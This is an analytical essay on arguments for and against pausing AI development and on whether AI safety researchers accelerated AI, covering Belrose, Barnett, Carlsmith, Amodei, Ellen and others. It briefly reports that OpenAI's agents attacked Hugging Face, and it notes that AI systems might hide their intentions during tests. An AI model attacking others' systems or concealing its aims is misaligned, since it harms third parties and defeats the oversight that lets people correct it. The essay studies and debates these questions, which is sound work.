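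Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes a paper by Bostrom, which finds that it is often best to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI-level systems arrive, because researchers can then test those systems and use them as assistants. His argument counts against pausing early but supports being able to pause later.

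Belrose's second concern was that a pause would cause a faster takeoff. When progress is gradual, each new AI system is only a little more capable than the last, so researchers can use the older, tested system to help align the new one. After a sudden jump, they might have no trusted system capable enough to help, and no second chance if something went wrong. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such jumps.

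Most pause proposals in 2023 did not restrict chip development. Belrose calculated that if chips kept improving at the same rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. She accepted that lifting the pause gradually would help, but argued that companies would still gain compute faster than they would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would lift the pause carefully while other countries were catching up.

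David Manheim, who took part in the same debate, called this a straw man, saying that nobody was proposing to stop temporarily and then remove all limits. He wanted a pause as a stopgap while governments built lasting international rules. Belrose answered that a global agreement was highly unlikely, so the stopgap might not lead to lasting rules.

Her argument assumes that progress would be gradual without a pause. She had good reasons to expect this in 2023, when the main way to improve a model was to train it with more compute, which had diminishing returns. Since then, AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. If that makes takeoff fast anyway, there is less gradual progress for a pause to disrupt. But an overhang could also do more damage than in 2023, because a company could use its stockpiled chips to run thousands of AI researchers.

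### Development underground and abroad

Belrose's third concern was that AI development would move to places where nobody was watching it. She assumed that only some countries would pause, because each country could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to join or cheating. Secret laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computers abroad. The least cautious researchers would work for foreign companies, and foreign governments would invest in AI to get ahead. Legal laboratories would look for loopholes, such as building models with too few parameters to fall under the rules and using them more efficiently. Enforcement would get harder every year as chips became cheaper.

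She also expected the pause to worsen relations between countries. The pausing countries might be tempted to attack a rival before its research advanced too far, and they might fight among themselves about when to resume.

Some proposals have changed since then. The 2023 open letter did not cover chip development, but Plan A starts with the United States and China declaring all their compute. Belrose's criticism of a pause in a few Western countries does not apply to one that both countries join and can verify. Nobody has agreed to such a pause, though, so her criticism still applies to what a campaign might achieve in one country.

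Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within a country. Governments already ban some research, such as work on biological weapons, and a serious effort to enforce a law usually deters many people. He is much less confident about enforcement between rival countries. Inspectors can look for data centres, but research on better methods is far easier to hide. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty banning it, partly because the treaty had no effective inspections.

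He disagrees with the assumption that a rational government will race no matter what its rival does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If you expect your rival to race, racing is the better choice, because it lowers the risk and gives you more say over the future if people survive. But if your rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and winning is probably not worth that. Each country therefore does best by doing what the other does.

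Under these assumptions, telling everyone that the other side will certainly cheat makes cheating more likely. But a government that thinks the risk of extinction is negligible has little reason to go slowly, even when its rival does. In that case, a pause that reached only the cautious countries would have the effects Belrose described, and the amount of harm would depend partly on how fast the others caught up.

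### A pause that nobody can end

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) had the opposite worry in the same 2023 debate. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions on advanced AI that delayed its spread by more than ten years.

He found historical examples of both outcomes. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and the three-month moratorium on nuclear power that Germany announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a plan to abandon it. A government can also effectively ban a technology through regulation. Companies can legally build nuclear plants in the United States, but regulators have added so many restrictions that nuclear capacity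 has barely grown since 1990.

Barnett thought an AI pause would tend to last because nobody knew how to prove that an AI system was safe. Good behaviour in tests cannot prove it if the system might be hiding its intentions. An overhang could make people even less willing to end the pause, because the longer it lasted, the bigger the jump in capabilities they would expect when it ended.

The overhang argument depends on a pause ending suddenly, while Barnett's depends on it not ending, so a single pause cannot do both kinds of harm in full. A critic can still count both as risks, since nobody knows whether or how a pause will end. Reducing one risk may also increase the other. For example, an automatic end date guards against a permanent ban but makes a sudden end more likely.

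Barnett objected to a long pause mainly because of the power needed to enforce it. Using an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, he suggested that people might eventually train human-level AI for about $1 million at 2023 prices, and that the cost would keep falling. Even if an international ban made chips more than ten times as expensive, a decade of progress might offset the increase. Researchers can find better methods with small experiments, so governments would also have to monitor what people studied and published. Barnett thought a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Such a state might do lasting damage to institutions and culture and, in the worst case, prevent advanced AI forever.

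Belrose shared this fear. She opposed even an effective global pause because she thought the institutions enforcing it would make permanent tyranny too likely.

One commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting totalitarianism. This is a good reply to the claim that campaigning for a pause makes tyranny likely, but if it is right, a pause may not last. Carlsmith suggests limiting the danger by controlling compute. He thinks a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous AI this way for at least a few years, without the frightening surveillance that controlling research would require.

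Matthew Barnett would have accepted a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023, he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. There is now concrete evidence of dangerous behaviour, which weakens that premise but doesn't settle when a pause should end. Under both Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's Halt and the superintelligence statement, a pause would last until experts were confident that AI is safe, which could easily take a very long time.

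### Costs that supporters of a slowdown accept

Carlsmith wants governments to be able to restrain AI development, and thinks even a limited slowdown could do a lot of good. But he also lists several ways trying to get one could do more harm than good.

He worries most about concentrated power. A domestic regulator can decide which AI systems are safe without controlling any of them, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. This is harder between rival countries. If the United States had to show an international body that its next model was safe, the evidence might include its most valuable technical secrets, and a staff member who passed them to China could speed up a secret project there. Countries might avoid this problem by merging their projects, or one country might become strong enough to impose rules on the rest. Either way, very few people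 could end up controlling the most powerful AI. Schmied also lists centralised power as one way AI safety work could backfire, because it raises the risk of authoritarian rule.

Carlsmith replies that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power, in a company or a government. Extra time might help countries build checks against this, and they could divide oversight among several independent bodies or set an end date for its powers. He does not claim to know which effect is larger.

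Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states if only democracies restricted their companies, or if an agreement gave an authoritarian country time to catch up. In principle, an agreement could keep every country in its current position, but Carlsmith would not be surprised if the leaders lost some or all of their lead in practice. He thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Net safety value counts only extinction and loss of control to AI, so it does not measure all the harm a pause could do. A pause could make both less likely and still leave the world with a permanent dictatorship.

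Waiting also exposes people to other dangers for longer. If safe superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent nuclear war, people would die in each year of delay whom it could have saved. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and uses a figure of 0.1 percent a year for the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he thinks an extra year of waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of a well-run pause to do that easily. The case for waiting weakens as safety progress slows, or if existing AI makes other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, more likely in the meantime.

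A pause could also give governments more control over AI, especially their militaries. Bostrom gives the example of a pause that exempts national security work, which would push AI development out of civilian companies and into military projects with less public oversight. Governments could avoid this by applying the pause to military projects too, as Yudkowsky wanted, but they would have to give up the systems they most wanted to keep.

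Campaigning for a pause could do harm even if a pause would be a good idea. A clumsy campaign might polarise people without making anyone safer. Bostrom adds that if campaigners warn of disaster, governments ignore them and nothing terrible happens, people may take later warnings less seriously. IFP's approach of setting thresholds in advance carries less of this risk because it doesn't require anyone to say that disaster is close. A campaign might also fail, using up money and effort that could have gone into technical safety research. Carlsmith thinks the chance of success is still worth serious effort, but he disagrees with those who want the AI safety community to give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

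## The case that safety researchers have sped up dangerous AI

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all started with help from people who feared advanced AI. Critics think these companies have brought dangerous AI closer, and that safety researchers add to the harm by funding them, working for them or supplying them with ideas. Most of the history behind this charge is well documented, but it is much harder to work out how fast AI would have advanced without these people.

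### How worried people helped to start three AI companies

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early advocate of AI safety. According to TIME, he met Hassabis in 2009 while working at University College London. They founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman, and Legg has led its work on making AGI safe.

DeepMind's founders needed money. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI, because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Yudkowsky introduced them, and Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds AI safety work, invested after the first round, and his fund ended up with only about 1 percent of the company, according to his comment on *DeepMind was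 funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

The community's main contribution to DeepMind's funding was Yudkowsky's introduction of its founders to Thiel. Thiel was less afraid of a robot uprising than of superhuman AI taking too long to arrive. DeepMind might have found another investor without Yudkowsky, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $600 million. Before the sale, according to one of Hodson's sources, the companies signed an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. Elon Musk and Sam Altman still distrusted DeepMind under Google, and they founded OpenAI as a nonprofit rival in 2015.

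In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) acknowledges that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

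People still argue about whether the grant sped up AI. Someone involved in the grant later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that OpenAI would have started anyway and would probably have raised its next funding round before 2019. The writer hoped the grant had slowed OpenAI down by giving it less reason to become a for-profit company quickly. Another commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1 percent chance each time of a breakthrough that would attract much more money.

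On those numbers, if OpenAI could otherwise have afforded 50 draws, the $30 million grant raised its chance of a breakthrough from about 40 to 55 percent. But OpenAI's original backers had offered up to $1 billion. If it could have used all of that, its chance was already close to 100 percent, and the grant hardly mattered. Musk, the biggest backer, left soon afterwards, so OpenAI probably could not count on the full amount.

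OpenAI's safety researchers had a much larger effect through their own work. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published the method now called RLHF, which they had tested on simple tasks such as teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try it on a language model strong enough to hold a real conversation about human values, but OpenAI's first GPT model was too weak. So his safety researchers joined Alec Radford, who had led the work on that model, and trained larger models that became GPT-2.

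In January 2020, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and others published a paper on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data, more compute and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Anyone who read the paper could estimate the gain from a larger training run. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when most researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should go as fast as possible but hold back the finished model, giving the company time to make it safe before competitors caught up.

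OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, sooner than Amodei had intended. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book about OpenAI, Karen Hao (2025) lists scaling laws, code generation and RLHF among the safety projects that later made the company a commercial success. Many of the people most worried about AI felt that Altman had turned their work against its purpose.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they announced in 2021. They no longer trusted Altman, and they hurried because their scaling laws implied that competing at the frontier would keep getting more expensive. Tallinn invested in the first round. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also invested, on Karnofsky's advice. In 2022, Anthropic raised another $580 million, including $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam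 Bankman-Fried, then a major funder of effective altruism. Most of this money came from people who shared the founders' worries, so the community's role in starting Anthropic is much clearer than its role in starting DeepMind or OpenAI.

Remmelt Ellen, who wrote a critique of Anthropic's founders on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety-minded people repeatedly lose trust in one company's leaders, back new founders who promise to be more careful, and end up adding another company to the race.

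### People who moved from safety to capabilities

Amodei is the best-known example, though it is hard to say when he moved from safety to capabilities work. The safety teams he ran at OpenAI were training some of the largest models in the world, and the company then made him vice president of research.

Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, took the same ideas to a competitor when he joined DeepMind in October 2019. Soon after, he circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling up large language models. DeepMind put more resources into these models after GPT-3 came out, though GPT-3 probably persuaded more people than the memo did.

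The most controversial recent case involved Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders. In April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise human jobs. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil were leaving Epoch to run it with Matthew Barnett, who had already left and had warned in 2023 that an AI pause might never end. The three wanted AI to automate all work "as soon as possible", and pointed out that workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year.

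Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Others suspected that Epoch's research had been contributing to capabilities work all along. The announcement is weak evidence for that, because it shows only what the three founders planned to do next.

Forum commenters also disagreed about whether Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. Some thought its job was to find out what was happening in AI without taking a side. But Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers would have assumed that it shared their worries. One commenter asked whether an organisation whose views change should offer to return donations it received before the change. This matters in AI because an organisation's views can easily change during a two-year grant.

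Some people who take jobs at AI companies still think AI should develop more slowly, including Karnofsky and Carlsmith, who both work at Anthropic.

### Why it keeps happening

The job market can lead people who want to work on AI safety to advance capabilities instead. In *Request*, a short forum post, Soares (2023) asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. One of the first people to reply was struggling to find a job in AI safety, and their fallback was to join an AI company, learn as much as possible and hope to do safety work there later. Another reader pointed out that students can't quite major in technical AI alignment, and that the closest degrees and jobs make the problem worse. People who learn to train and debug large models can use those skills for safety or capabilities work.

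A third reader suggested that safety organisations hire far more people than they need, to keep those people out of capabilities research. Someone replied that this would reward people for threatening to work on capabilities.

Safety organisations probably couldn't have afforded it anyway. According to estimates Hao cites, AI safety research backed by effective altruists received a little over $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. FTX, one of the two main sources of the increase, collapsed in November 2022. By comparison, Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was $1 billion. Companies could also give safety researchers access to the newest models, which most nonprofits could not.

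Social ties made these moves easier. Hao describes an effective altruist scene in Silicon Valley whose members mostly worked, lived and dated among themselves, and online forums where people encouraged each other to join AI companies and influence them from inside. When Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. These ties don't prove that the grant was a bad decision, but living with OpenAI employees would have made it hard for Karnofsky to judge the company's effect on the world impartially.

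Some people came to see AI as less dangerous. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote after the Mechanize announcement that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that on balance he supported faster AI development so that people could benefit sooner. He stressed that his colleagues held a range of views.

A commenter gave three possible explanations for why the founders started Mechanize: they knew it was harmful and did it for their own benefit, they talked themselves into thinking it was good, or they came to that view honestly. The commenter leaned towards the last, because the founders had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments for AI risk for some time. Their motives don't change Mechanize's net effect on safety, but they do affect what would prevent the next case. Better-paid safety jobs might retain people who need work, but would do little to retain those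 who no longer believe in the danger.

AI safety also attracts people who find AI exciting. Someone who expects AI to transform the world may fear it and still want to help build it. Soares acknowledged that some people who simply want to work on capabilities will convince themselves that their work helps alignment.

These explanations come mostly from individual accounts, so they are a poor guide to how often people drift. But they suggest that sincere people can drift without ever deciding to switch sides.

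### What the critics object to

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmental activists. Exxon would do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace would do "fossil fuel safety", and they would all go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might eventually get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought that AI safety worked much like this. People who believed that AI might end the world, and that delaying it was the best hope, were congratulating their friends on jobs that sped up its development.

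Alexander took the charge seriously because safety advocates had helped to create the leading AI companies. But he did not conclude that the community should turn on those companies, because he thought a campaign to shame them would mostly hurt the ones that respond to shaming and leave the lead to others.

Soares made a narrower request, asking people to stop if they were pushing the frontier of AI capabilities directly and for its own sake. He asked only for a temporary stop, because he thinks people should build AGI eventually, once they understand what they are doing. He also exempted alignment researchers whose work sometimes advances capabilities as a regrettable side effect. He thought the request was still worth making because plenty of people push the frontier deliberately. One reader objected that the exemption made the request useless, since anyone likely to read the post would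 claim to be covered. Someone replied that many people see faster progress in capabilities as a benefit, and that any of them could come across the post.

According to a clarification posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he considered OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind much better than most AI developers but still wanted them to stop advancing the state of the art.

In 2023, Mowshowitz warned that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on capabilities and making things worse. He thought that working on core capabilities, or funding that work, was about the worst thing such a person could do. He considered building applications less harmful, though successful ones attract investment that pays for more capabilities research. In a later interview, he said it was reasonable to join an AI company to do safety research if the person had checked that the work was real and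 would not end up as capabilities work.

Some people extended this caution to alignment research itself. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023) gives MIRI as an example, though it argues that such withdrawal does more harm than good. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its results private by default, partly because it feared speeding up capabilities. One person familiar with the policy later said that MIRI should have shared more with other alignment researchers.

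Ellen's critique is harsher and focuses on Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him. Ellen mainly complains that they had bad reasons for scaling up GPT so quickly.

One reason was that another company would soon do it if they didn't. Ellen doubts this. Google invented the transformer, the design GPT is based on, but even after GPT-3, its head of research could not persuade the company's leaders to pool their compute for one giant model. Researchers at Meta also failed to get the resources they wanted. Both companies committed fully only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Similarly, a Chinese AI researcher said investors in China would not have given anyone $1 billion for such a vague goal.

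Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Its rivals' slow reaction is good evidence that OpenAI sped up the arrival of such a product, but it doesn't establish by how many years. It is also unclear how much of the speedup was due to people from the safety community. Ellen acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work and that Radford, Altman and others also pushed for it.

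But OpenAI might have run out of money without the larger models. Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft OpenAI needed to win over before the $1 billion investment, and he came to support it after researchers showed him a larger version of GPT-2 in April 2019. If the safety researchers had refused to work on GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested, and OpenAI might not have had the compute to train GPT-3.

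Losing a few years of preparation would be a very large loss. In the hypothetical example of the safety team, each year of preparation lowers the risk by a fifth, so a method would have to cut the risk by almost half to make up for three lost years. However, an earlier ChatGPT does not necessarily bring dangerous AI forward by the same amount. For example, if chips or electricity later became the main obstacle, some of the early lead would disappear.

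Amodei's other argument was that OpenAI could use its lead to make models safe before releasing them. This could work only if OpenAI kept its methods to itself and waited, but its researchers published papers describing them. OpenAI delayed releasing the code for GPT-2 by about nine months, but outsiders could use the published descriptions to train their own versions. Ellen also thinks that RLHF dealt mostly with superficial problems that any company selling a chatbot would have had to fix, a claim that many alignment researchers dispute.

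People at OpenAI also argued that using the available hardware early would prevent a dangerous overhang later. Christiano has said this effect looks real in hindsight. He guessed that it mattered more than all the extra work the AI safety community could have done if AI had advanced more slowly over the previous five years.

Ellen replies that using more chips leads manufacturers to make more of them. Microsoft built new data centres partly to serve OpenAI, Nvidia expanded production, and Altman later tried to raise money in the United Arab Emirates for new chip factories. If early scaling used up one overhang while paying for a much larger chip industry, it may have made dangerous AI arrive sooner but no more gradually.

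Ellen thinks the same people continued to race after they founded Anthropic. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it had held back its first Claude model in 2022. The next month, reporters obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. In October 2024, Anthropic became the first company to release an agent that could operate a web browser by itself.

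Anthropic's leaders argue that safety-minded people need to be at the frontier to influence how others there behave. Ellen accepts that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI and that none of these releases went far beyond what competitors already had, but objects that a company can be less reckless than its rivals and still be reckless. The pitch is better evidence for the charge than the releases, because it shows that Anthropic was planning to overtake other companies while telling the public it did not want to speed up AI development.

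### When safety research slows down only the careful companies

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a different reason for concern in 2026. On this account, safety research can raise the total risk even if it never makes an AI system more capable:

1. Researchers show that companies need an extra safeguard, such as a longer series of tests.
2. No law requires it, so careful companies adopt it and reckless ones don't.
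3. The safeguard costs the careful companies time and compute, and they fall behind.
4. The reckless companies' stronger models attract more investment and help build even stronger ones, so their lead grows.
5. The company most likely to build very dangerous AI is now a reckless one.

Suppose every company normally finishes a new model every six months, and the careful ones adopt tests that add a month to each model. After three years, the reckless companies would have finished six models and the careful ones five. The gap would be larger if each model also sped up work on the next. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses new models for AI research, a safeguard that could have this effect if its competitors do not copy it.

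A company can also lose customers by being cautious. The writer gives the example of Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department. The designation stopped federal contractors from using Anthropic's products.

The writer thinks the claim that caution slows a company down is one of the weakest parts of the argument, and concedes that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Careful companies may gain advantages that offset the delay. For example, businesses might prefer a more reliable model, and some researchers might accept less money to work for a company they trust.

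The argument and the charge about RLHF also apply to different kinds of research. Reckless companies will adopt a safety method that improves their products, so it won't put careful companies at a disadvantage, though it may speed up the whole industry. A method that only adds expense or work probably won't speed up the industry, but reckless companies will ignore it. Research that took little money or work to adopt and didn't improve capabilities would largely avoid both problems.

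The writer proposes spending more on lobbying and policy, if necessary by taking money from research. If the law made every company adopt the same safeguards, careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for using them, and failed safety tests would slow the whole industry down. The argument therefore supports binding rules more than it opposes safety research, since regulators would need researchers to tell them which safeguards to require.

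## The case for safety researchers working on or near capabilities

People who defend this work often accept much of the critics' account of its history. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers have helped to speed up AI, citing Amodei's early work on GPT as an example. He also sees a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. He went to work there anyway in November 2025, to help design the character of its model Claude.

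Defenders of this work tend to mix four arguments: that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, that a careful company at the frontier can set standards its rivals copy, that AI would have advanced almost as fast without any one person's help, and that faster AI may be acceptable or even good. These arguments justify different jobs. The need to study strong models could justify testing a finished model without justifying training a larger one, whereas the view that faster AI is good could justify almost any job in the industry.

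### Studying the most capable models

Weak models don't show the failures that worry people most. In his September essay, Amodei compared studying the alignment problems of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The attack on Hugging Face supports him, since researchers learned from it and no 2023 model could have carried it out.

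Paul Christiano gave a more practical reason in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session on an online forum, soon after leaving OpenAI, where he had managed the alignment team. He said there was a reasonable chance that people would fail at alignment by doing a poor job in the final rush, even if the problem was not extremely hard. He argued that teams that had practised on the best available models would do better, and that if the problem did need big new ideas, somebody would still have to test them on real systems and put them to use.

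The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against taking any job at a frontier company. It credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark safety research, but argues that companies will use any safety result they can to improve their products. Even a test for dangerous capabilities gives developers a score to raise. A confidentiality agreement may also stop researchers from taking their knowledge elsewhere. The post's most serious objection is that safety research gives companies an excuse to keep scaling, and that no major company would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop.

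That last claim now looks too strong. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But the pause was only partial, and it came only after a real attack on another company.

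A researcher can also study a model without helping to build it. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research do safety work without training frontier models. As outsiders get more access, this argument becomes a weaker reason to join a company, and it was always a weak reason to work on capabilities there.

Amodei's gold mine also suggests that researchers already have plenty to study. That supports having built models as capable as today's and then slowing down, which is roughly what he now proposes. The next models will probably have failures that today's do not, which a defender of capabilities work could cite as a reason to continue. But the same will be true of the models after those, so this reason gives no basis for deciding when to stop.

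### A careful company that rivals copy

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He means showing that careful practices are possible and then using competition to spread them, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it follows. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk analyses to oversee the industry better.

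He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for companies that are behind.

Mowshowitz replied in December that Anthropic is running two races and drawing its rivals into both. It races towards superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and its competitors speed up in response. That might be worthwhile if the leading company's practices were good enough to prevent a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's are still "woefully inadequate". He also used the footnote to argue that if a company in second place can get others to improve their practices, Anthropic doesn't have to be first. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much influence Anthropic would lose by dropping to second place and how much its lead speeds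 up everybody else, and nobody has measured either.

The recruiting argument has another weakness. Mowshowitz worries that candidates mention a practice mainly to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. But a rival that only wants to attract recruits can copy the parts of a practice that recruits see and skip the expensive parts.

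Safety frameworks, in which companies set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous, are a useful test of this. Anthropic published one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed, so the idea clearly spread, but it is less clear whether much substance spread with it. A commenter on *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework* thought the third version of Google's framework was worse than the second, because it described its section on alignment as merely "exploratory" and "illustrative". The commenter had not read the new version carefully, and considered every company's framework too weak for small changes to matter. Anthropic has also loosened its framework. Carlsmith mentions critics' complaint that it weakened its protections against theft of model weights by no longer covering employees with access to the weights. He thinks the change may have been reasonable, but that such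 revisions show how little anyone can rely on voluntary policies when competition intensifies.

Anthropic's reputation for safety also attracts people to capabilities work. Samin writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think it is good for the company to be at the frontier, and that they would not do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, the race to the top has drawn researchers into the capabilities race who would otherwise have stayed out. That should count against the strategy, even if every practice Anthropic promotes is good.

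In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-policing by the industry. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. It is preparing to sell shares to the public and talks of a potential $30 trillion market. A company in that position may be a bad choice to set standards, even if it sincerely wants higher ones.

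Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Frontier companies can do some things more easily than outsiders, such as publishing alarming results from their own models or using those models to automate a great deal of safety research. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He also says a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he distrusts any story in which the company does good in ways that cripple its business.

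Insiders can also make warnings more credible. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that if everyone who worried about AI left the field, the remaining experts would agree that there was nothing to worry about, and governments would believe them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter asking for tools to slow AI down, is good evidence that insiders add credibility. It now has 1,386 signatories from frontier companies, including OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. The letter would have carried much less weight if it had come from people who had refused to work in AI.

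A new employee has far less influence than Schulman or Sutskever. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* doubts that anyone joining now could slow a company from inside, because they would first have to reach a senior position and then resist the company's incentives to move fast. It is slightly more sympathetic to people who join to raise the alarm. But companies will probably keep the most alarming information among senior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance.

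Employees may also change their minds for bad reasons. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey noted that most safety people who join frontier companies probably expect to resist the incentives better than others do. He promised several people close to him that he would donate all the extra pay if he took such a job. This would remove much of the financial temptation, but he would still work with colleagues who thought the company was doing the right thing.

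### One person's effect on speed and on safety

In the same 2021 session, Christiano said he would be a small part of a large field even if he worked full-time to speed up AI, which he wasn't trying to do. He was a much larger part of the safety work that people would miss if AI arrived sooner. He therefore felt fairly comfortable about the balance, unless alignment research wasn't helping much, in which case he had a better reason to stop doing it.

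This argument can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 500 on safety, and that dangerous AI is ten years away. A new safety researcher will do ten person-years of work in that time. Some of her results also help capabilities, speeding up the field half as much as an average capabilities researcher does. This speeds up the field by 0.005 percent, so dangerous AI arrives about four hours early. The other 500 safety researchers each lose those four hours, or a quarter of a person-year in total. She therefore adds forty times as much safety research as is lost to the earlier arrival.

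More generally, let *C* be the number of capabilities researchers, *S* the number of safety researchers, and *s* the amount she speeds up capabilities, measured in average capabilities researchers. She adds more safety research than the speedup removes as long as *s* is less than *C*/*S*, which is 20 in this example.

| Her effect on capabilities (*s*) | Dangerous AI arrives earlier by | Safety research others lose | Safety research she adds |
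|---|---|---|---|
| Half an average capabilities researcher | 4 hours | 0.25 person-years | 10 person-years |
| 20 average researchers | 1 week | 10 person-years | 10 person-years |
| 200 average researchers | 10 weeks | 100 person-years | 10 person-years |

One reader of Christiano's session doubted that safety researchers have only an average effect on capabilities. If safety researchers are right about AI, they must have understood something important that most of the field has missed, so they might contribute as much as a much larger group. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic supports this. A few people who took general AI seriously before most others helped work out scaling laws and build GPT-3. If such a group brought dangerous AI forward by one year, the other researchers in the example would lose 500 person-years, which fifty people would need ten years to make up.

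Some defenders answer that this is no longer true, because most researchers at frontier companies now take general AI seriously and one more who does will make little difference. This is plausible for an ordinary recruit, but the main worry has always been the rare person with an unusually good idea about what to build next, who could still contribute as much as hundreds of others.

The formula also seems too permissive. With these numbers, somebody could work on capabilities all month, spend one working day on safety research, and break even, yet few people who worry about AI would call that job harmless. The formula goes wrong partly because it counts only the safety research done in the extra time, when governments could also use that time to pass laws or negotiate treaties. If a year is worth ten times the safety research done in it, the break-even point falls from 20 average researchers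 to two.

The same arithmetic can favour campaigning. Ten person-years is about a week's work for 500 people, so a campaigner who delayed dangerous AI by more than a week would do more for safety research than a typical researcher could in a decade.

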